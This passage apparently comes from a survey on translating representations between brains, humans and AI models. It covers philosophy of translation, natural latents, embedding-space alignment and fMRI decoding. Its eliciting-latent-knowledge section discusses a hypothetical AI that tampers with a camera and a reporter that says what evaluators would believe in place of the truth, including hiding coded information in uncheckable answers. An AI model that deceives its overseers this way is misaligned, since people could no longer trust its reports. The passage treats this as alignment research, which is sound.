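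López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the evidence as support for the Platonic hypothesis, suggesting that brains and models could be approaching the same representation of reality. The control with untrained models is a good reason to be cautious about the part of this argument that relies on model size. A shared sensitivity to language also fits the results, and it is a more modest explanation than a shared representation of the world.

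Activations from a language model's middle layers tend to match brain activity better than those from its last layers. A plausible reason is that the last layers are specialised for predicting the next word, while the middle ones contain more general information about the text. Antonello and Cheng found that similarity to the brain grew during training as the middle layers combined simpler features into more complex ones.

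The layer that best matches people can be in the middle or at the end, depending on the model. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* compared vision models with human behaviour instead of brain activity. Transformers trained on images with text matched people best in their middle layers, but every convolutional network, an older design, matched them best in its final layer.

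### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Brain scores and many comparisons with human judgments depend on fitting a map from the model's features to human data, and this fitting can hide differences between models. For example, one model might describe fruit mainly by size and another mainly by colour. If researchers can rescale each model's features to fit the data, both may accurately predict the choices of a person who judges fruit by colour, even though only the second resembled her before the fitting.

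Avitan and Golan tested how serious this problem is by using data generated by a known model. They first fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS judgments, each with a linear map. This map has p² adjustable numbers for a layer with p activations, or 589,824 for a layer with 768. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial choices with as much randomness as people show, refitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, and checked which model best predicted new artificial choices. If the method worked, the model that had generated the data would predict them best.

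With a few thousand triplets, the right model ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. With 100,000 triplets, typical of smaller experiments, it ranked first less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it ranked first less than 80% of the time.

Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters didn't make them easier to identify. One version of CLIP repeatedly matched data from other models best, so the errors weren't random. The hardest models to identify tended to be those whose similarities changed most during fitting. When Avitan and Golan added ten more models, the success rate fell to about 70%.

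Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting people. A researcher who always chooses the most accurate fitting method will therefore tend to choose one that is bad at telling models apart. Identifying the right model is harder still in real studies, because the data come from a human mind, which isn't among the candidate models.

The problem affects some results more than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues aimed to make models more human-like and more useful, and they tested both on new data, so their success doesn't depend on having found the process people use. Demircan and colleagues derived their linear map from the learning tasks rather than from human judgments, so its better predictions of odd-one-out choices are harder to attribute to flexible fitting. Brain scores are more vulnerable because the map is fitted to the recordings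 themselves. But Avitan and Golan simulated only choices, and they caution that their results can't show how severe the problem is for brain data.

They suggest choosing items on which the fitted models disagree, since more data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. In the fruit example, a lime, a lemon and a watermelon would be a poor test if both fitted models picked the watermelon. A triplet on which the models still made different choices after fitting would be better, because a person's answer would count against at least one of them.

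## Whether a translation between two representations has a right answer

Better test items can separate two models only if the models would give different answers to some of them. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that two translations of a language could fit everything anyone could observe about its speakers and still be incompatible. If the same is true of translation between people and machines, a translator could pass every possible test and there might still be no fact about whether its translation is the right one.

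### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean attached rabbit parts or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because both are present wherever there is a rabbit. Pointing doesn't settle which meaning is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

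The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would seem to favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part". But she must already have translated the local word for "same" to ask the question. If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", a "yes" fits "rabbit part" equally well. Whenever an answer counts against a translation, she can keep that translation by changing how she translates another word.

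Quine held that if two translation manuals both fit all the evidence, no further fact makes one of them correct. This goes further than saying that evidence can run out. When a detective has no more evidence, there is still a fact about who committed the crime. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) restates his argument in statistical terms, as a case where the same observations are compatible with different hidden states. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist to an engineer trying to work out what a machine's categories refer to.

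### Mistakes that evidence can expose

Many wrong translations are easier to rule out than Quine's. Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, tested this in an artificial world of 32 scenes. Each scene contains one to four triangles or circles, either red or blue, and either fast or still. An invented language has single words for "red and fast" and "red and still", and words for odd and even numbers, but none for shapes. A learning program starts with 32 possible meanings for each word (8 single properties and 24 pairs) and eliminates those that conflict with how the speaker describes a scene.

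In one run, the program matched the word for "red and fast" to the meaning "red and triangular". The two meanings fit the same shapes if every fast red shape is a triangle and every red triangle is fast. A fast red circle would have exposed the mistake. When the program picked test scenes at random, it accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of 50 runs. It accepted none when it chose scenes that distinguished between the remaining meanings and tested unresolved words a second time. It also learned more words this way, an average of 4.7 out of 6 compared with 4.2.

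Sometimes no available scene can separate two meanings. If everything red were also fast, for example, "red" and "red and fast" would always apply to the same things. The program then reports all the remaining meanings instead of choosing one.

These results came from a simulated speaker that never made mistakes, and the correct meaning was always on the program's list. When Cordella and Cappelli tried words whose meanings were not on the list, the program learned none of them by itself. When a language model suggested further meanings, the program learned 18% of them with one model and 72% with another, and still accepted no wrong ones. Careful testing can therefore prevent many errors, but only among proposed meanings. It can't distinguish rabbits from Quine's rabbit parts, because both are present in exactly the same scenes.

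### Matching shapes without labels

Matching representations by their geometry has a similar problem. The earlier systems A and B both placed three animals at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, in the order whale, cow, shark in A and whale, shark, cow in B. Without the labels, the two sets of points match perfectly, but the match pairs A's cow with B's shark and A's shark with B's cow. A researcher who used only the distances would measure no error in the resulting translator, even though it swapped cows and sharks.

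Other arrangements can be matched equally well in more than one way. Three evenly spaced points on a line match another such set in two ways, one the mirror image of the other. Three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle match another such set in six ways. Large sets usually have more distinctive shapes, so a perfect match between thousands of points would be good evidence for a pairing. But real systems match only roughly, and the best overall fit could still swap similar items, such as lemons and limes.

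Researchers can avoid this by using a link from outside the geometry. If they show both systems the same photograph of a cow, they know which point in each system is the response to it. But this doesn't completely settle what the points represent, for the same reason that correlation didn't settle whether a brain state was about dogs. A vision model's response to cows could represent cows or a texture typical of cows. A photograph of a cow-patterned sofa could help distinguish the two.

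### Whether a scheme could be untranslatable

Quine's worry was that there could be too many translations. There could also be none. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists with different paradigms can't fully translate each other's claims, as *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* explains. Donald Davidson considered the extreme case in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), and argued that we can make no sense of a conceptual scheme that is wholly untranslatable. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

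1. Anyone who has a conceptual scheme has a language that expresses it.
2. If a scheme fits all the evidence, the sentences that express it are largely true.
3. We have no grasp of what makes sentences in another language true apart from translating them into our own.
4. Therefore, we can make no sense of a scheme that is largely true but untranslatable, and nothing could count as evidence that someone had one.

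Davidson also considered the idea that a scheme organises the world instead of fitting it. A person can organise a wardrobe only if it contains separate things, such as shirts and shoes. So anyone who can say what a foreign scheme organises has already begun to translate it.

One objection to Davidson's argument is that a conceptual scheme could exist even if we couldn't recognise it. A young child can't translate a conversation between two electrical engineers into anything she understands, but the engineers still have concepts. Machines raise a further difficulty because they provide evidence of representation that doesn't depend on translation. If a network accurately predicts how proteins fold, and changing its activations changes its predictions systematically, researchers have good reason to think that it represents something about proteins before they can say what. Activations also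 aren't sentences, so a network could have an ontology without a language in Davidson's sense.

Even if Davidson is right about total failure, translation could still fail in part. He replied that we can interpret people only by assuming that they agree with us about most things, and that we can then describe any remaining difference as a difference in either concepts or beliefs. Suppose a sailor calls a whale a fish. He may wrongly believe that whales have gills, or he may use "fish" for anything with fins that lives in the sea. Davidson thought there was no sharp line between the two descriptions. His doubt about how to classify disagreements is reasonable, but it doesn't show that every concept has a translation. A machine could share most of our concepts and also have a few that nobody can put into human words.

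### Interpreting a system from scratch

Davidson called his approach *radical interpretation*. The interpreter starts without knowing what the speaker means or believes, and has to work out both together. If he looks at a clear sky and says a word she has translated as "rain", either he is mistaken or her translation is wrong. She assumes that people are usually right about what is in front of them, so she revises the translation. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) explains that Davidson required an interpretation to show how sentences are built from parts and to be testable with the evidence the interpreter has.

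Davidson's interpreter had to rely on behaviour. In 1974, David Lewis proposed a version of the problem in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants, and what his words mean. Nobody knows this much about a person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Lewis's version to AI systems, whose weights, activations and training history researchers can know.

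Chalmers wants to use these facts to work out a system's *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes towards a claim, such as belief or desire. Knowing which concepts are active in the system is not enough, because if the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole claim isn't enough, since it matters greatly whether a system expects a war or wants one.

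Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, an automatic record of a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move would win with probability 0.8, then the goal of making that move. A reliable log would require a theory of which internal states count as which attitudes. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory, although partial ones may be good enough for some systems.

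Access to a system's internals makes Quine's problem easier but doesn't remove it. Suppose one activation in a network depends on how many rabbits are in view, and another on how many ears. Researchers could change each and see which one affects how the network counts rabbits, without first translating a word for "same". However, Chalmers notes that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave the content of those states indeterminate. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. He expects a good theory will need both use and information.

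The right answer may also depend on facts outside the system. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be just like someone on Earth and yet mean something different by "water". If so, two identical networks in different surroundings could also represent different things. Chalmers suggests that researchers add facts about the surroundings when they have them, and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

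What a system represents could also depend on its history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a person. According to Landau and Keren, Nicholas Shea accepts that the copy's states would have no settled content at first, but would gain it as the copy learned from its surroundings. On this view, a network that got its weights by coincidence would at first represent less than a trained network with the same weights.

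### Natural latents

Models often explain observations using *latent variables*, which are quantities that aren't themselves observed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be certain that a latent variable in its own model can be recovered from another agent's model. They were responding to Quine's 1975 point that two models can make identical predictions by completely different internal means.

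Suppose that half the coins in a box land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Alice and Bob watch someone draw a coin and toss it in two runs of 1,000. Alice's model includes the type of coin as a latent variable, and this variable meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the type, the two runs are independent. Before she knows it, a first run of mostly heads makes her expect mostly heads in the second. Afterwards, the first run gives her no further information about the second.
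- Redundancy: Alice can work out the type from either run alone, since there is practically no chance that a coin of one type would produce a run typical of the other.

If Λ is the latent variable and X₁ and X₂ are the two runs, the conditions are

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) and Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂),

where f₁ and f₂ are the rules for working out the type from each run. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

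Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both runs, and Bob's latent variable also satisfies mediation, then the value of his variable determines the value of hers. For instance, Bob may classify coins by the year they were made and the machine that made them, and have no concept of the two types, but the year and machine must still determine the type.

To see why, suppose the value of Bob's variable left a probability p that the coin is the type favouring heads. Both runs come from the same coin, so either both indicate this type or neither does, and the probability that both do is p. But the runs are independent given Bob's variable, so this probability is also p × p. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so Bob's variable leaves no doubt about the type.

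Alice's variable is certain to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses only if it satisfies redundancy, meaning that she can work it out from each run separately. She needs to be able to use each run because Bob could choose either one as his variable. Once he knows one run, it can't vary with the other.

In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the theorem to cover small errors. They consider a coin whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ask whether most of the first 1,000 tosses were heads. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 tosses has an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the answer, mostly because the coin might be close to fair. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

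The bias is also approximately a natural latent. The runs are independent given the bias, and each run reveals it to within about 3 percentage points. Long runs matter because, with the two types of coin in the box, a single toss would still leave 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the type.

Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of temperature. Each region of a gas in equilibrium has the same temperature, and the detailed movements of molecules in distant regions are roughly independent once the temperature is known. If a machine's model of the gas met the theorem's conditions, people could calculate the temperature from the model's latent variables, even if the machine had no concept of temperature.

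The theorem partly answers Quine. It shows that, for some variables, two agents who predict equally well can't have unrelated information, however different their models are. But it can't settle whether "gavagai" refers to a rabbit or to attached rabbit parts, because one is present whenever the other is, so their presence carries the same information.

### When the guarantee fails

The most demanding assumption is that both agents make the same predictions. Suppose Bob thinks someone swaps the coin for another random coin from the box between the two runs. He then expects the runs to be independent, so his model needs no latent variable to connect them, and Alice can't recover the type of a single shared coin from it. The agents need to agree only about the observations that the latent variable explains. But people often want to translate a machine's model because it predicts better than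 theirs, and in those cases the assumption fails.

Bob also has to explain why the two runs are related, because a table with the probability of every pair of runs would let him predict as well as Alice without any latent variable. Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into the same parts, or the two conditions may hold for her parts but not for his.

Some systems have no natural latent, and some human concepts may not correspond to one. The concept of a weed is one example, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants, which can't be learned from any part of the plant. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that a translation exists. Alice still has to find out how Bob's variable determines hers, and the calculation could be too complicated for her.

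### When an agent changes its own ontology

An agent may also need to translate between its own old and new models. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

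De Blanc tested a possible solution on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five locations. He looked for maps between the old and new models that would allow each to simulate the other. To test a map, one translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a move there, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's prediction, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

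The best solution matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It divided the new middle location about equally between the two old middle locations. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right end.

The answer was clear partly because the agent's senses and movements stayed the same. It could tell the left end from the right, and it knew that moving left in one model corresponded to moving left in the other. If it had known only that it was at an end, and had no way to match its moves between the models, the mirror-image translation would have fitted equally well. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models.

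A programmer could try to avoid ontological crises by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which don't depend on its model. De Blanc thinks this is unsatisfactory, because people care about the world, and an agent with such a goal may try to manipulate the readings.

### Two reporters that fit the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, shows how sensor tampering makes translation important for AI safety. Its example is a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, forecasts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

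Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond whether or not it is there. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering. People would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is really in the vault. They can use cases where they are certain of the right answer to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions.

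This training could produce a *direct translator*, a reporter that translates what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, a person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and works out which human description applies.

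The training could also produce a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Their answers to "Is the diamond still there?" would be:

| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | No diamond | No | No |
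| A thief took it after tampering with the camera | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training set includes only cases like the first two rows, both reporters fit it perfectly, so the training answers give no reason to prefer the honest one. If people sometimes answer incorrectly, the human simulator will fit the answers better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching a predictor's variables to human ones *ontology identification*. It differs from Quine's problem because the diamond is either in the vault or not, so the two reporters can't both be right. But people don't know the right answers in the cases where the reporters disagree, so they can't use those cases for training.

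One possible solution is to have a person secretly tamper with the camera and provide the correct answers. But a reporter could learn to simulate a better-informed person who checks for every trick a human could think of. If AI assistants taught people more about the world, the reporter could simulate people with that extra knowledge. Either reporter could still be wrong about a plan that exploits a fact about transistors that no human understands. People could also try adopting the predictor's model, but it might not have a variable for diamonds.

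Another approach is to favour reporters with certain internal properties. For example, a penalty for complexity might favour the direct translator, which needs only rules for translating concepts, over the human simulator, which needs a complete model of a person. But as predictors become more complex, these rules may grow longer, while the model of a person stays the same size. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler.

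Researchers could instead penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, while the direct translator can look up where the diamond is before the video is complete. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this too, in which a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and then decides whether to steal it. Once the camera has been tampered with, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides. The human simulator can therefore answer before the robber decides, while the direct translator has to wait, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

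Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it would fail, because they want methods that still work for systems much more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that training will usually produce a human simulator. They thought a penalty for computation time might work if the training questions were suitably difficult.

### Proposals since 2021

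The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The winning proposals dealt with the counterexamples the center had already published, but the center found further problems with the main approaches.

One idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. A direct translator should help more, because its answers describe the actual situation. But a dishonest reporter could hide information in answers that people can't check. For example, what it says about the far side of the moon could be a code for something in the vault.

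Another proposal was to penalise answers that change suddenly when the situation changes only slightly. A robber might put a fake screen in front of the camera, taking half as long on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator would give similar answers about them, but a human simulator would switch to saying that the diamond was safe. To apply this penalty, researchers would need to know which situations are similar, and the predictor's activations may be a poor guide. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would change its activations very little but reverse the meaning.

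In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that accurately reports its beliefs. Even if all the feedback is correct, the method could always produce an agent that instead gives the answers its evaluators would accept. Feedback can't depend directly on facts that the developers can't observe. In the paper's example, developers train an AI to answer questions about reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. They want to ask it whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine to check its answers against.

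The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is. A method that depends only on behaviour could therefore still work in practice, although the behaviour seen in training can't prove that it has. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a system's internals.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality, so that it learns how its answers should depend on who is judging them. Users would then ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model would have to infer what "ideal" means, which could be an evaluator who knows the truth or only a very attentive person watching the video.

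The paper's case for optimism rests partly on evidence that models contain knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs. It cites Burns and colleagues (2022), who found, without using human labels, directions in models' activations that carry information about whether statements are true. A reporter could use such a direction in addition to the model's answers. But the direction might instead track what people generally believe, and researchers could check this only by testing it on questions where common belief is wrong and they know the right answer.

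## Mapping one vector space onto another, including from brain recordings

When two systems represent items as lists of numbers, a function that maps one system's lists to the other's can translate between them. The function is easiest to find from pairs of lists that the two systems produced for the same items. Methods differ mainly in how many pairs they need: some need thousands, some a few, and some none.

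### Fitting a map to known pairs

Suppose one system places "cow" at (2, 0) and "shark" at (0, 1), while another places "cow" at (0, 2) and "shark" at (−1, 0). A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the first system's points exactly onto the second's. If the first system places "whale" at (4, 3), we can use the same turn to predict that the second will place it at (−3, 4).

Real embeddings rarely match exactly, so researchers look for the closest fit. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two systems' embeddings of item i, they choose the map W that minimises

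Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²,

the total squared distance between the translated embeddings and the second system's own. In the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, W can rotate or reflect the space but can't stretch it. A computer can solve this problem exactly, without any training. It adds up the products xᵢyᵢᵀ to get a table M, then factors the table as M = USVᵀ, where U and V rotate or reflect and S only stretches. The best map is W = VUᵀ, which leaves out the stretching.

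One pair is not enough to determine the map, even in two dimensions. If researchers knew only the cow's position in each space, a reflection that swaps the coordinates would fit as well as the quarter turn, but it would put the shark at (1, 0) instead of (−1, 0). Many text embeddings have 768 dimensions, and determining the map can take up to 768 independent pairs.

Researchers can also let W stretch some directions more than others. This helps if one system gives an attribute more weight than the other does, but a more flexible map is more likely to fit chance patterns in the sample. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so it can't correct the differences between the distances in vision models and those in language models.

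### Describing items by a few anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map. They pick some items that both systems have embedded, called *anchors*, and describe every other item by its similarity to each anchor. With k anchors, the new description of x is

r(x) = [cos(x, a₁), …, cos(x, aₖ)],

where cos(x, a) is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the cow and the shark are the anchors, the whale's description is (0.8, 0.6) in both systems, although its coordinates differ. Sailors can likewise describe a ship's position by its distance from a few lighthouses, whichever way up they hold the chart.

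The method assumes that the two systems differ only in ways that preserve angles, such as rotation, reflection or rescaling. Shifting all of a system's points changes its angles, so the embeddings should first be centred on zero.

Moschella and colleagues tested the assumption on Word2Vec and FastText, two older sets of word embeddings with different training data. They took about 20,000 words that appear in both and chose 300 at random as anchors. The average cosine between a word's two embeddings rose from 0.01 before the conversion to 0.86 after it, and a word's closest match in the other system was then usually the word itself. The other neighbours matched less well. The overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two systems was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, where 1 means the same ten words and 0.34 means about five in common.

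A component trained on these descriptions from one system can then work with another without further training. The anchors don't have to be identical items. For reviews in two languages, they can be pairs of corresponding reviews. But they need to cover the subject, since similarities to a few animals would do little to distinguish a car from a lorry.

### Translating without any pairs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, also worked without anchors. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings of whole texts from one model's space to another's. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings but has neither the original texts nor the model that embedded them. The attacker knows what language the texts are in and can freely use a different embedding model.

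In vec2vec, each model has an input adapter, a small network that converts its embeddings into a shared space. A network shared by both models then processes the result, and each model's output adapter can convert it into that model's embeddings. To translate an embedding from model 1 to model 2, vec2vec applies model 1's input adapter, the shared network, and then model 2's output adapter.

The translator trains against *discriminators*, networks that learn to tell translated embeddings from real ones, much as a forger might improve by trying to fool an expert. Other discriminators try to tell which model an embedding came from once it is in the shared space. Fooling them all makes the translations look right as a group, but individual translations could still be wrong. If texts about cows and texts about sharks were equally common, for example, a translator could swap them without changing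 the overall picture much. Training therefore includes three more penalties:

- Reconstruction: an embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- Round trip: an embedding that goes to the other model and back should also come back unchanged. If F₁ translates from model 1 to model 2 and F₂ translates back, the penalty for model 1 is the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
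- Pairwise relations: translation should preserve how similar embeddings are to one another.

The round-trip penalty stops the translator from merging different texts, but it would not penalize a translator that swapped texts about cows with texts about sharks and then swapped them back on the return trip. The pairwise penalty can, because texts about horses are probably closer to texts about cows than to texts about sharks. For one pair of models, vec2vec found the right match 91% of the time. Removing the round-trip penalty, the pairwise penalty or the discriminators in the shared space reduced this to 0%.

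Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million short passages per model, with no passage in both sets. The passages came from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They tested translation from each of five models to each of the other four, for 20 directions in all. The table shows how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct text's embedding than to any other, among 8,192 candidates (800 for tweets). "Related" models share the same underlying network design, BERT.

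| Test texts | Unrelated models | Related models | Related models, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers | 0.82–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Tweets | 0.53–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Medical records | 0.01–0.60 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

On familiar text, accuracy was above 0.9 in 18 of the 20 directions. Six of those were between related models, whose embeddings hardly needed translating. The other results are more impressive, because untranslated embeddings from unrelated models scored 0.00.

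On medical records, the accuracy of translation between two of the unrelated models, GTR and E5, was only 0.01 in each direction. The right record still ranked well above the middle of the list on average, so the translation kept some information. But for some related models, translating made the match worse. The translator had evidently learned a map that suited its training texts and was less reliable on other texts.

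Training was also unstable. For unrelated models, only 3 of 15 runs from different starting weights reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone* that someone without matched pairs can't tell which run is best. They averaged over runs instead and found that 41% of candidates were closer to vec2vec's translation than the true match was, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

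Even so, an attacker might learn something from a good run, because existing programs can turn embeddings into rough text once they are in a known model's space. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that the reconstructed text revealed information from up to 80% of 50 company emails, though any leak counted, however small. An email saying that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement.

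### Simpler methods, and matching images with text

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces the competing networks with a single linear map. The program sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and measures how similar the cluster centres are to one another. It then looks for the pairing of centres that makes the two patterns of similarity agree best. It repeats this 30 times and uses the paired centres as anchors, which gives each text a rough counterpart in the other model. A Procrustes fit to these counterparts gives a first map. The program then repeatedly uses the map to find better counterparts and refits the map to them.

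With about 26,000 texts per model, Dar's method scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on the same kind of queries and answers. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. But it still assumes that both sets of texts come from the same source, because otherwise their clusters might not correspond. For one pair of models, it often produced a worse map until Dar increased the number of clusters to 30. Someone without matching pairs to check against might not have noticed this.

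Schnaus and colleagues extended this approach to models trained on different kinds of data. Their method, GeoWarP, looks for a map and a matching at the same time, by minimising

Σ Tᵢⱼ ‖Wxᵢ − yⱼ‖²

over all combinations of an item i in one system and an item j in the other. Here Tᵢⱼ is how strongly the method matches i with j, and W can't stretch the space. If T were known, finding W would be a Procrustes problem, and if W were known, the best matching would be easy to calculate. GeoWarP alternates between the two. Random starting points rarely lead anywhere useful, so it begins by matching clusters, as Dar's method does.

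Researchers tested GeoWarP on photographs and captions with 21 combinations of a vision model and a language model, without telling it which caption went with which photograph. On average, 15% of candidates were closer than the true match. This rose to 24% when the captions and photographs came from different collections. The map sorted small photographs into ten categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But with CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, only 0.06% of candidates were closer than the true match. GeoWarP mostly recovers the type of scene and the broad category of object, so it might match a photograph of a beach with the caption of a different beach photograph.

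A few pairs improve the map considerably. In a test with one vision model and one language model, rival methods that rely on pairs needed 100 to 500 to match GeoWarP's result without any pairs, and one of them never matched it.

GeoWarP works only if the two systems already have similar geometry. Across pairs of models from fields such as medicine, chemistry and astronomy, CKA explained 69% of the variation in how well GeoWarP worked. But calculating CKA requires matched items, so researchers without them can't yet reliably predict whether the method will work. Much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible, and Schnaus and colleagues expect such text to be harder to match with images.

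### What a match without pairs shows

A program can find the right pairing on its own only if the two systems arrange the items in similar ways. Its success is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, which researchers calculate using a pairing they supply. Jha and colleagues take their results as support for a strong version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models of the same kind converge on a universal structure that a program can learn without being given any pairs.

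The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the text models all learned from human writing, and translation between them worked best on texts like those the translator had trained on. On medical records, the translator found the right match less than 30% of the time in 11 of the 14 translation directions between unrelated models. And people wrote the captions specifically to describe photographs.

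As with the rotated colour chart, shared structure doesn't establish shared meaning. Researchers can check matches between text models against the original texts, but if nobody can interpret a system's inputs, a good fit wouldn't be enough to determine what its states represent.

### Decoding text from brain activity

Researchers can also treat a person's brain activity as one of the two spaces. They record activity while the person sees or hears something. Because they know what they presented, they can pair each recording with a language model's embedding of the same material and fit a map from recordings to embeddings. For a new recording, the map produces an embedding, and a program searches for text that matches it.

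Some evidence suggests that a simple map can work. According to *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, a linear map from a language model's embeddings of captions can predict activity across large parts of the visual system when people look at the scenes the captions describe.

Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, recorded six people with fMRI for about 17 hours each. The participants watched 2,180 videos, most a few seconds long. Other people had written 20 captions for each video, and Horikawa fitted a linear map from brain activity to the average of a language model's embeddings of those captions. To describe a new video, his program starts from a meaningless placeholder. It repeatedly blanks out or inserts words, uses a second language model to fill the gaps, and keeps the versions whose embeddings best match the embedding decoded from the brain activity. After 100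 rounds, this produces a readable description.

Horikawa then tested whether each description was closer to the captions of the right video than to those of 99 other videos. This was true about half the time for each participant, compared with 1% by chance. These results come from brain activity averaged over five viewings.

The participants were native Japanese speakers and the descriptions were in English, so the program was not transcribing silent speech word for word. Accuracy was almost as high when Horikawa left out the brain's language regions. This partly answers an objection reviewers raised to a related study, *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, in which a single decoder handled both images and captions. People may picture a scene as they read about it, or silently describe an image as they look at it, the reviewers noted, so a decoder could work for both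 without finding any abstract meaning the two share.

The language model that fills the gaps could also have made the descriptions more coherent than the brain data justified. To check this, Horikawa trained a version of the map on captions with their words in random order. The resulting descriptions contained relevant words but were incoherent. He also shuffled the words of finished descriptions, which still identified the videos fairly well, but less distinctively. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from what is in a scene, and some from how its parts are related. He hasn't established whether the method would work for unusual relations, such as a man biting a dog.

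Horikawa describes his method as an interpretive interface rather than a literal reading of the mind. Its output depends on the captions used to train it. The people who wrote those captions described what they saw, not how they felt, so the program's descriptions rarely mention emotions. If one participant watched a dog with delight and another watched the same dog with fear, the program could describe both experiences as a dog running across a lawn.

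*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that maps in the opposite direction, from text to brain activity. The program builds a text word by word, predicts the brain activity that each candidate text would cause, and favours candidates whose predictions match the recording. Tang and colleagues applied it to stories that people heard or imagined and to films.

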